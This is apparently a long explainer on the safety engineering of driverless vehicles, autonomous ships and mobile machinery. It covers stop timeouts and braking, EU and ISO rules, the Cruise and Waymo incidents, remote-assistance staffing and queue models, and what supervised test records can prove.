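A ship in a channel has no brakes, so it keeps moving after its engine stops. It also loses much of its steering, because a rudder works best with water from the propeller flowing past it. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore, and about four minutes later it hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six road workers died. The ship had a full crew and two pilots, whose warning gave police time to close the bridge to traffic. An uncrewed ship would need backup power that starts quickly enough, an anchor that works without anybody on deck, and a way to send that warning automatically.

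The European Union makes a similar distinction for machinery. If power steering fails on an ordinary mobile machine, the driver must still be able to steer long enough to stop, whereas on an autonomous machine a steering failure must not affect safety. A slow machine in a wide field might meet this requirement by stopping at once, but a faster one on a narrow track might need a second steering system.

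### How long to wait for a lost signal

In the depot analysed by Pandey and colleagues, a van stops if its radio link breaks or lags by more than 3 seconds. They base this limit on the van's on-board sensing range of 10 metres, a distance they say it travels in 3 seconds at its top speed of 15 mph.

The van travels about 20 metres. At 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, it covers its 10-metre sensing range in about 1.5 seconds, before it starts to brake.

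A safe timeout has to leave room for braking. Let *v* be the speed, *R* the distance ahead that the van can count on being clear, *d* the delay before the brakes take hold, and *a* the rate at which they slow the van. The van travels *vT* while it waits for the timeout *T*, *vd* during the delay, and *v*²/2*a* while braking. The total must be no more than *R*:

> vT + vd + v²/2a ≤ R

Dividing by *v* and rearranging gives the longest safe timeout:

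> T ≤ R/v − d − v/2a

The table uses the study's 10-metre range, with an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds and an assumed braking rate of 3 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 seconds | Longest safe timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph (8 km/h) | 6.7 m | 3.8 s |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 13.4 m | 1.2 s |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 20.1 m | 0.07 s |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 26.8 m | None |

At 15 mph, the safe timeout is shorter than the tenth of a second between updates to the van's path, so the van would have to start braking before the next message was due. With these brakes, a 3-second timeout is safe only up to about 6 mph. Using that timeout at 15 mph would require a clear distance of about 30 metres. Brakes twice as strong would allow a timeout of 0.6 seconds at that speed, but they would be more likely to throw a loader riding in the back.

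Elsewhere in the study, Pandey and colleagues give a stopping distance of more than 10 metres at speeds above 10 mph. If so, at 15 mph the van could not stop within its own sensing range even with a perfect radio link, so no timeout would be short enough.

The van's own emergency braking should still work while the link is down, so the timeout matters most for people its sensors miss. The formula also assumes that nobody steps into the clear stretch after the last message, so a careful team would set *R* well below the full sensing range.

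The depot's emergency stop buttons have a similar weakness. Each one stops only the vehicles within 10 metres. Pressing one would not stop a van 12 metres away, which at 15 mph would reach the button in 1.8 seconds.

### Stop systems and operating zones in mines

The all-stop, one of two kinds of group stop in the mining standard ISO 17757, lets an operator halt a group of machines at once from the control centre. The 2017 edition defined the group as every machine in the operating zone, but ISO (2019) changed it to every machine that the operator supervises. If two operators share a zone, one operator's all-stop may therefore leave the other's trucks moving.

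A remote stop is a separate system that ISO requires if the risk assessment shows a need for it. A person on the ground carries a device that halts every machine within a set range or in the zone. The team sets the range in the risk assessment, and if they allow for speed and braking distance, this should avoid the problem with the depot's buttons.

ISO recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and braking. A haul truck at 40 km/h covers 11 metres during each second of delay, so a surveyor deciding how close to stand needs to know the maximum delay.

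After either kind of stop, the machine cannot move again until an operator intervenes. ISO calls this the halted state, which is not always a safe state. A truck may halt under an unstable rock face, for example. The machine also has an approach mode for people who need to reach it, in which it will not move unless somebody on board acts. This protects a mechanic under the truck from a restart by somebody in the control centre who does not know the mechanic is there.

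The depot's plan for restarting after a power failure is less cautious. Its central computer stores the last 10 seconds of the yard's state so it can resume from there. But people keep walking while the power is off, so after a one-minute failure the stored positions could be wrong for everybody in the yard. The system should scan the yard again and wait for a person to confirm the restart.

Autonomous machines may work only in a designated area, the autonomous operating zone. An access control system, which can be a physical barrier or an electronic system, monitors and authorises the people and equipment that enter or leave. A fence blocks everybody, including a lost visitor. An electronic boundary is easier to move as the mine grows, but if it depends on tags, it may not detect somebody whose tag has a flat battery. According to ISO, the farming standard has separate parts on operating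 zones and on systems that protect against obstacles.

### A fence, detection or both

European machinery law gives manufacturers of autonomous mobile machinery a choice between these two approaches. Under section 3.3.3 of Annex III, the European Union requires the machine to meet one of the following conditions, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are necessary:

- it moves and works in an enclosed zone, with guards or protective devices around the edge
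- it has devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby that could create a risk

The instructions must also describe the machine's intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives an order. The regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules for road vehicles, so it may not apply to a converted delivery van but may apply to a vehicle built only for yards.

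The two options reduce different parts of the risk, as do the other measures that replace a supervisor:

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed zone | Exposure, because fewer people are in the machine's path | No protection for people who have to work inside |
| Detecting people | Likelihood, because the machine stops before contact | People whom the sensors miss |
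| Lower speed | Severity and likelihood: half the speed means a quarter of the energy and of the braking distance | Little effect on crushing against a wall |
| Remote stop or timeout | Likelihood | Distance travelled before braking starts |
| Deliberate restart | Likelihood of a second injury, and severity for somebody who is trapped | A person who presses reset without looking |

A fence may be enough for a robot that works alone in a locked store. Long Field has a public footpath, so the farmer cannot easily enclose it and the tractor has to detect people. A depot where loaders sometimes enter the vans' area probably needs both a fence and vans that detect people.

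Combining a fence with detection works well because few causes would make both fail. Fog can blind two cameras together, but it does not affect a switch on a gate. Suppose the gate fails to stop the vans once in every 1,000 entries, and the sensors miss one person in 100. If those failures are independent, both fail in one entry in 100,000. However, a loader who wedges the gate open removes that protection for everybody until somebody notices.

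### The Cruise collision

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, on the evening of 2 October 2023, belonged to Cruise and was trying to reach a safer stopping place. The car had nobody on board and no supervisor watching in real time. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the events for Cruise:

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
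| −0.78 seconds | The pedestrian landed 6.5 metres ahead of the robotaxi, which was travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 seconds | The robotaxi's software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then ran over her |
| +1.78 seconds | It stopped |
| +1.83 seconds | It started moving again, with the pedestrian underneath |
| +5.8 seconds | A mismatch in wheel rotation put it into a degraded state |
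| +8.8 seconds | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

The car had detected the collision and stopped, but its next action was wrong because the software had misidentified where the impact happened. The software inferred the location from the positions of objects it had tracked just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar (laser) sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact, but to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal one.

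The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software classed the position as unacceptable and drove on. It never recognised that somebody was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software stopped the car because of the wheel mismatch, which it treated as a fault in the car. Without the mismatch, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

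Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident, so a study that looked only for faults could have missed it. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise paid for the analysis, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light, which makes the findings against Cruise more credible.

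The initial impact is more disputed. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But it also calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the software had ordered braking when the pedestrian landed in the lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Koopman emphasises this calculation because fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automated driving.

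The industry calls the intended result of a pull-over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this is an overstatement, because the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The roadside is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but moving there is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case they connected within about 5 seconds, when the car was already pulling over, so a short wait might have prevented the dragging with little disruption to traffic.

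Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software. According to *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said that an updated car would have remained stationary in the same accident. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

### The cost of false stops

Staying still after every suspected collision also has drawbacks, because false stops block roads, waste time and can cause accidents. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to have its cars pull over so quickly because of public criticism of its stranded cars.

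NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers stranded cars and hard braking at Cruise. None of the strandings NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or injury. The agency found that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. However, crash data would not show the harm from a delayed ambulance, so the finding does not address the complaints from San Francisco's emergency crews.

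NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. The figures do not give a rate of false stops, because the count included every event above a set threshold and some of the braking was probably necessary. In an account that NHTSA published, Cruise said that unexpected braking was much rarer in its cars than with human drivers and that software updates had reduced it further. Cruise still recalled its fleet to correct how the software predicted the movements of vehicles close behind.

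False stops can also weaken protection, because people look for ways around a system that keeps interrupting their work. They may tape over a sensor, wedge a gate open or press reset without looking. Engineers can do the same in software, as Uber's did when they added a one-second delay before emergency braking because of false alarms.

A safer way to reduce false stops is to wait for confirmation only as long as the stopping distance allows. Suppose the depot's radio loses 1% of its messages at random. A van that stopped at the first missing message would stop about every 10 seconds. If it waited for three missing messages in a row, it would stop falsely about once in 28 hours of driving. The extra 0.2 seconds adds 0.9 metres of travel at 10 mph, and the wait stays well within the safe timeout of 1.2 seconds. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a parked lorry blocks the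 signal, so the depot should measure them before choosing how many missing messages trigger a stop.

The van can also slow down before it stops. If it starts slowing from 10 mph to 5 mph after 0.3 seconds without a signal, it can wait about 2.8 seconds in total for the link to return before starting its final stop, and still halt within the same 10 metres. Many short interruptions would then cause only a brief slowdown, which gives the loaders less reason to defeat the system.

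## Supervising machines from a distance, and many at once

A driverless van that has stopped safely still needs somebody to decide when it can move again. Companies with driverless fleets usually give this job to people in an office, who may be hundreds of kilometres away. Remote staff see less than a person at the scene, their picture arrives late, and they see nothing if the link fails. They may also be looking after many other vehicles, which divides their attention.

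### What distance does to oversight

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving lorries, replied that its remote staff give information and advice but cannot drive the lorries. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, replied that nobody watches its cars continuously. When a car is in an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an available agent looks at the scene, answers, and then returns to a shared pool. The exchange typically takes seconds.

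Nobody watches the car until it sends a request for help, so this is not direct oversight. It leaves out the first of the supervisor's five jobs, noticing the unexpected. The agent also joins partway through and may not know, for example, that a child ran behind a parked van 20 seconds earlier.

Delay is the time the signal takes to travel plus the time the person takes to respond. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the travel times. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, reported a usual time of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. At 50 km/h, a car covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. With that delay each way, the car would travel 3.5 metres before a remote driver saw the image, and another 3.5 metres while a command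 to brake was in transit. The Office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

In remote assistance, the agent's response time matters more than network delay, since a faster network would save only a fraction of a second. If an agent takes ten seconds to approve a path, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 14 metres in the meantime, so the vehicle has to check the path again with its own sensors before it moves.

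A supervisor can watch a machine continuously from a distance, but it is hard to divide that attention among several fast machines. Suppose the depot's supervisor watches ten vans by looking at each for two seconds in turn. In the earlier time test at 10 km/h, the supervisor had only 0.3 seconds to spare, so they can help only if a loader steps out while that van is on view or in the 0.3 seconds before. This covers 2.3 seconds in every 20, or about one case in nine. Ships usually allow more time. At 10 knots a ship takes six minutes to cover a nautical mile, so an officer on shore could check several ships in turn and still notice many dangers early enough.

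### Remote tasks that count as safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. An assessor can apply the same test to remote tasks, but has to consider what happens if the supervisor responds wrongly as well as if the supervisor doesn't respond.

| Remote task | If nobody responds | If the person gets it wrong | How to treat it |
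|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking | The vehicle moves with nobody driving | It may hit somebody | Safety function |
| Pressing stop, if the assessment relies on it | The vehicle keeps going towards a person | The same, or a needless stop | Safety function |
| Moving a vehicle off a level crossing | It stays in danger | It may move into traffic | Safety function |
| Calling an ambulance after a collision | The injured person waits | The ambulance goes to the wrong place | Safety function |
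| Confirming that the way is clear | The vehicle waits | It may drive into danger | Service if late, safety if wrong |
| Checking that the seats are clean | The next passenger waits | The passenger gets a dirty seat | Service |

The companies mostly discuss what happens when remote staff don't answer. Aurora's safety requirements say a lorry must remain safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its vehicles can drive and pull over without any connection. If tests support these claims on every stretch of the route, a late answer delays the vehicle without making it less safe, and the team does not need to count remote staff as a safeguard.

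Tesla also allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits them to 10 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a crash report with NHTSA classed as a remote operator collision. The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if the driver loses control or no validation signal arrives within a set time. A team assessing remote driving should look for the same protection.

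Every company told Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In response, the office cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. Because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, the office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether network delay played a part. But International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident, in Austin, Texas, and places the agent in Michigan, so overseas staffing was probably not the cause.

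A car requests help when it is uncertain about something, so it may be least able to reject a wrong answer on that point. It can use its sensors to reject a path with a cyclist in it, but it may not be able to tell whether a bus is loading children. The team should not treat the agent and the car's own check as independent safeguards without evidence from tests in which the agent gives deliberately wrong answers.

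Small error rates also add up across a fleet. Suppose 100 vehicles send a total of 50 requests an hour, agents give a dangerously wrong answer to one request in 1,000, and the vehicles reject nine in ten of those answers. The fleet would act on a dangerous answer about once every 200 hours, or about every eight days if it operated 24 hours a day.

### The supervisory function in European machinery law

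The European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This means "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts limited orders. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets these conditions:

- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These orders work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
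- The information gives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The machine cannot operate while the function is inactive.

In the STPA example, the farmer could tap "resume" at home while a farm worker was clearing a blockage by hand. If a purpose-built robot replaced the tractor, the regulation would not allow a button that relies on a single picture of the ground ahead, because the picture does not show the working area behind the robot. The rule is harder to apply to approving a detour around a plastic sack. This is not a stop or a move to a safe position, although the manufacturer might argue that it is a kind of start.

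The condition about seeing the machine applies to every order, including a stop. Read literally, it would require the manufacturer to disable the remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor may most want to use it. A machine that stops by itself as soon as the supervisor loses the view avoids this problem.

The duty to alert the supervisor is difficult to reconcile with surveillance that is not permanent. A supervisor who is doing something else depends on the alert, but the machine will not send one if its sensors miss a walker. It may also send no alert in a situation that its designers did not foresee and so did not program it to report.

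On one workable reading, the supervisor need not watch the device constantly as long as it is always on. Alerts would then tell the supervisor about slow problems, such as mud building up on a sensor, and the machine would handle fast ones by itself. Section 3.3 supports this reading because it requires the control system to perform the safety functions even when a supervisor gives an order. A team therefore cannot rely on the supervisor to make up for sensors that miss people. The regulation leaves open whether the function is still "active" if the supervisor has left the room. A cautious manufacturer could have the machine stop unless the supervisor confirms their presence at intervals.

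The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (August 2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, confirmed the date after the EU had amended the regulation as part of wider changes to its AI rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, gives the same date. Under the amendment, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, including human oversight, by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may therefore have to revisit their supervisory functions within two years.

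### Command of a ship from shore

Shipping has more detailed rules about who is in charge from a distance. The IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and the code is voluntary for now. A binding version is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

An owner who uses the MASS Code has to show through a risk assessment that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis lists the main evidence as a description of the planned operations, the hazards, the operating limits, the fallback arrangements and the results of verification. The assessment also covers the remote operations centre, from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The centre needs its own certificate, and surveyors test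 its connection with the ship. The ship's record lists every centre approved for that ship.

IMO's definitions help a team assess a lost link. A "fallback state" is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its operating limits. In an "unsafe state", the ship is outside those limits but has not reached a fallback state. Suppose the limits require a working link and the fallback is to anchor. If the link fails in a busy strait, the ship is in an unsafe state until the anchor holds, and the team has to assess that interval as well as the anchorage.

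*The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (da Luz) explains that every ship under the code should have a human master who is responsible for it and able to intervene. The master may work from shore, in the remote operations centre, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides. If one centre serves several ships, its alert system should be able to sort alerts by ship and delegate them. The operator has to keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what people and software did.

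Lawyers disagree about how much the code settles. Besides the conflict between autonomy and required oversight, Friedman raised three objections to the draft:

- It was unclear whether software could run a remote operations centre without people.
- The draft did not consider how a ship's sensors and radio might affect innocent passage, the right to cross another state's territorial waters without threatening it. A coastal state could object to a ship that gathers information about it, even unintentionally.
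- The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something that humans cause, so pollution caused by an autonomous ship might fall outside the definition.

The adopted text only partly answers the first objection. It defines a remote operator as a qualified person, but defines remote operation simply as operation from outside the ship. On passage, the IMO asks governments to facilitate these ships if satisfied that the ships comply with the code and any additional measures needed in their own waters. This gives coastal states some discretion but does not address data gathering. On pollution, Friedman notes that states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels, and that keeping humans involved might help resolve the conflict.

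Da Luz responds to the broader worry that moving the master ashore leaves nobody really in charge. The Convention requires a qualified master and effective control by the flag state, but does not make the master's authority depend on being on the bridge. Da Luz sees more danger in a "capability gap", where somebody holds the responsibility without the information, time or means to carry it out. For example, a master must help people in distress at sea, but a master on shore can do so only if the ship has rescue equipment that works without a crew, which the code calls for.

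A risk assessment team can test for a capability gap more easily than it can settle a legal definition. Da Luz suggests trials with weak connections, changes of command, attempted overrides under time pressure and competing alerts from several ships. Kasimatis defends starting with voluntary rules as a way to gain such experience before the rules become binding. Kasimatis works for DNV, a classification society that assesses such ships commercially and so benefits from their wider adoption, but still lists the division of responsibility between the ship, the master and the centre as unresolved.

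### A queue for 100 vehicles

Competing alerts are partly a staffing problem. Suppose 100 vehicles each send a help request once every two hours, so the centre receives 50 requests an hour. If each request takes one minute on average, two supervisors can handle 120 an hour, and each is busy 42% of the time.

Some requests still wait, because they arrive at random and sometimes come close together. The standard queue model for two supervisors, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, gives:

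> share of requests that wait = 2ρ² / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time each supervisor is busy. With ρ = 50/120, the probability that a request has to wait is 0.245, or about a quarter.

| Supervisors | Time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 51 seconds |
| 3 | 28% | 6% | 28 seconds |

A manager who sees both supervisors idle for more than half their shift might remove one. The remaining supervisor could still keep up on average, but most vehicles would wait, and for several minutes. If a safety function can tolerate a wait of only ten seconds, even three supervisors are not enough to guarantee a response in time.

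Larger pools work much better on ordinary days. With 1,000 vehicles and 20 supervisors, the ratio is still 50 to one, but fewer than one request in 2,000 would wait, because all 20 supervisors are rarely busy at once.

If something made every vehicle send a request once every ten minutes, the 100 vehicles would send 600 requests an hour to two supervisors who can handle 120. If each vehicle stands still until it gets an answer, the queue eventually stops growing, because waiting vehicles send no new requests. The supervisors answer two requests a minute, as many as 20 moving vehicles send, so the fleet settles with about 20 vehicles moving and 80 standing still, each for about 40 minutes at a time. Half the fleet would be stationary within about ten minutes.

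The larger pool has no advantage in this case. Its 1,000 vehicles would send 6,000 requests an hour to supervisors who can handle 1,200, and again about 80% of the vehicles would stand still. A long record of instant answers on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how quickly supervisors would answer when the whole fleet has the same problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service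 and had its cars pull over.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The figure of 1,500 is about half the fleet that Waymo reported for six cities two months later, so it may count some cars more than once.

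Both accounts broadly fit the queue model. The requests arrived at about the same time because they had a common cause, and the people answering them fell behind. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the driving software could usually handle a dark signal, and that the request for confirmation was a large part of the problem. Neither account gives the number of requests or the time per answer, so nobody outside Waymo can check the model's figures against the event.

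The model leaves out some features of the real event. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case, and it would make each request take longer just as requests were increasing. Waymo also told the hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, so the same event had overloaded both remote assistance and the channel for dealing with its failures. The officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

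When hundreds of cars wait at junctions for confirmation at once, they can delay an ambulance, so the team should assess a fleet-wide stop as a separate hazardous event with its own severity. A risk study could easily have classed the confirmation request as a service function because a waiting car does not hit anybody, which is reasonable for one car on an ordinary day.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer requests. It introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. One piece of information can then replace thousands of separate answers. The change also removes a human check, so the team needs evidence that the cars cross dark junctions safely without it. Waymo has also started ranking problems by urgency and giving its hotline staff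 more training. Zoox describes making fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. In the example with 100 vehicles, this would mean cutting the fleet to about eight to bring requests back to the ordinary rate.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman said that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could be harder to handle than a power cut because it might damage the mobile network while increasing requests for help. Cars that can pull over without help would then have to find a place to do so on blocked streets.

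### Staffing figures and inquiries in 2026

Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This is close to the 50 in the example, but the cars are not all in use at once. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 per hour of an agent's work. It says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

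These figures cannot show whether 70 agents are enough. With the request rates and one-minute answers from the example, 3,000 cars would send 1,500 requests an hour on an ordinary day, and 70 agents could handle 4,200. If an outage led 1,000 cars in one city to send a request every ten minutes, the total would rise to 7,000 an hour. Cars in cities with normal power would then wait in the same queue, unless the company reserved some agents for them. Actual capacity may be below 4,200, because Waymo certifies agents only for particular types of request, and its US-based response team handles the most complex ones.

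All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars send requests for help to remote staff. Waymo gave the total size of its staff and fleet in its letter, but two weeks later, at the San Francisco hearing, its representatives declined to give a ratio of remote staff to vehicles or a date for increasing capacity.

On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance. On 6 November, the agency opened a narrower investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over reports that they had passed stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after a software update that Waymo completed in November 2025 to prevent them. According to International Business Times, the agency wants to know why the incidents continued and whether the original recall dealt with the problem. Because of the Austin case, investigators may have to examine the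 remote agents' answers as well as the software.

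## Whether a supervised safety record predicts an unsupervised one

Before a company removes the supervisor from a vehicle, most of its evidence comes from supervised trials. The crash rate in these trials reflects the combined performance of the software and the supervisor. If the software misses a pedestrian and the supervisor brakes in time, the crash log shows no crash, just as it would if the software had worked.

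Two systems with the same supervised record can therefore perform very differently alone. Suppose two manufacturers have each tested a delivery van, and one uncaught demand in 100 injures somebody. The harm-rate formula used earlier to value a supervisor gives these results:

| | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per 10,000 hours | 2 | 100 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 50% | 1% |
| Injuries per million hours, supervised | 1 | 1 |
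| Injuries per million hours, unsupervised | 2 | 100 |

Van B fails 50 times as often, but its supervisor catches almost every failure, perhaps because dealing with one every 100 hours keeps them alert. A depot that compared only the crash records would have no reason to prefer van A.

Real fleets have shown a similar divergence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared Uber's human drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruises in San Francisco. The supervised cars crashed about as often per mile as Uber's drivers, while the driverless Waymos crashed less often and the driverless Cruises more often. The samples were small, and the supervised group combined several companies, so the study cannot show what Waymo's or Cruise's own supervised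 record would have predicted.

Public data does not allow a comparison of supervised and driverless crash rates, even for Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded IIHS, examined US robotaxi crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and identified 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Of these, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision, according to Carrier Management (2026). But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a supervised crash rate.

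### Counting interventions

The simplest way to separate the machine's performance from the supervisor's is to count how often the supervisor has to step in. In 10,000 hours, van A's supervisor would do so about once and van B's about 99 times, so the difference would be clear long before either van injured anyone.

The count works only if each intervention responds to a real demand. A careful supervisor takes over before being sure that the software has failed, because waiting could kill someone. If van A's supervisor also braked 50 times for pedestrians whom the van was about to avoid, van A would appear to fail half as often as van B, when it actually fails a fiftieth as often.

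California has required companies that test automated cars to report "disengagements", in which the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety, but each company largely decides which takeovers safety required. One might report every takeover, while another leaves out those that its engineers later judge unnecessary. A company can also report fewer disengagements by testing on quiet roads or, dangerously, by discouraging its supervisors from intervening.

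A falling intervention count can mislead even within one company, because it equals the number of demands multiplied by the share that the supervisor catches. The count falls if the software improves, but also if the supervisor stops paying attention. To tell these apart, a company can review recordings of periods without interventions and look for demands that the supervisor missed but that happened to end harmlessly.

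### Replaying each intervention without the supervisor

A company can estimate which interventions mattered by simulating what would have happened without them. The simulation starts from the recorded positions and speeds just before the supervisor acted. The software then keeps driving while simulated road users respond to it. Engineers record whether the vehicle hits anything and, if so, at what speed and angle, to estimate the likely injuries.

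*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators around Phoenix and 65,000 miles without a driver. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, of which 18 happened on the road. The other 29, more than 60% of the total, happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not intervened, so a crash log alone would have omitted them.

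Replays also give statisticians more data, since simulated contacts are far more common than injuries. But their accuracy depends on how the simulated people behave. The simulation has to predict only half a second if the supervisor brakes that long before a collision, but if the supervisor takes over five seconds early, a cyclist might have swerved, stopped or carried on, and the result depends on which of these the engineers assume. Cautious supervision therefore makes the replay less reliable, even though it makes the trial safer. Engineers can run each case many times with different reactions and report the range of results.

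A replay can also hide the original failure. If the simulation uses the list of objects the software detected, a pedestrian the software missed will be missing from the simulation too, and the vehicle will appear to drive safely. Engineers need to replay the raw camera and laser data, or add the missing person by hand.

The supervisor contributes to safety in some ways that leave no intervention to replay. If the supervisor cancels a trip because of fog, that decision adds neither a takeover nor any driving in fog to the record.

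### Test tracks and staged release

On a closed course, a team can let the system fail, using a dummy instead of a person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, on a track at the University of Michigan and in simulation. The system demonstrated only six of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations.

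The result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which use other software, but it shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses without putting the public at risk. Track tests work best for situations that a team has already thought of. A team can place a dummy loader kneeling behind the van 300 times, but only if it has considered that a loader might kneel there. The mix of situations on a track also differs from the mix on a road, so a team needs data on how often each situation occurs on the road before it can convert test failures into a crash rate.

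A staged release removes the supervisor first in easier conditions, such as slow streets in dry weather, and extends the service as evidence accumulates. This limits the damage if the prediction was wrong. The approach fails if the company treats success in one place as proof for the next. In the human benchmarks Waymo uses, drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A record from Phoenix covers far fewer of the difficult encounters that a car would meet in San Francisco.

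### What a record without accidents can prove

A company may hope to avoid these difficulties by driving a long way without a serious accident. The number of miles it needs follows from a short calculation. If events happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is:

> e^(−rn)

If events occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

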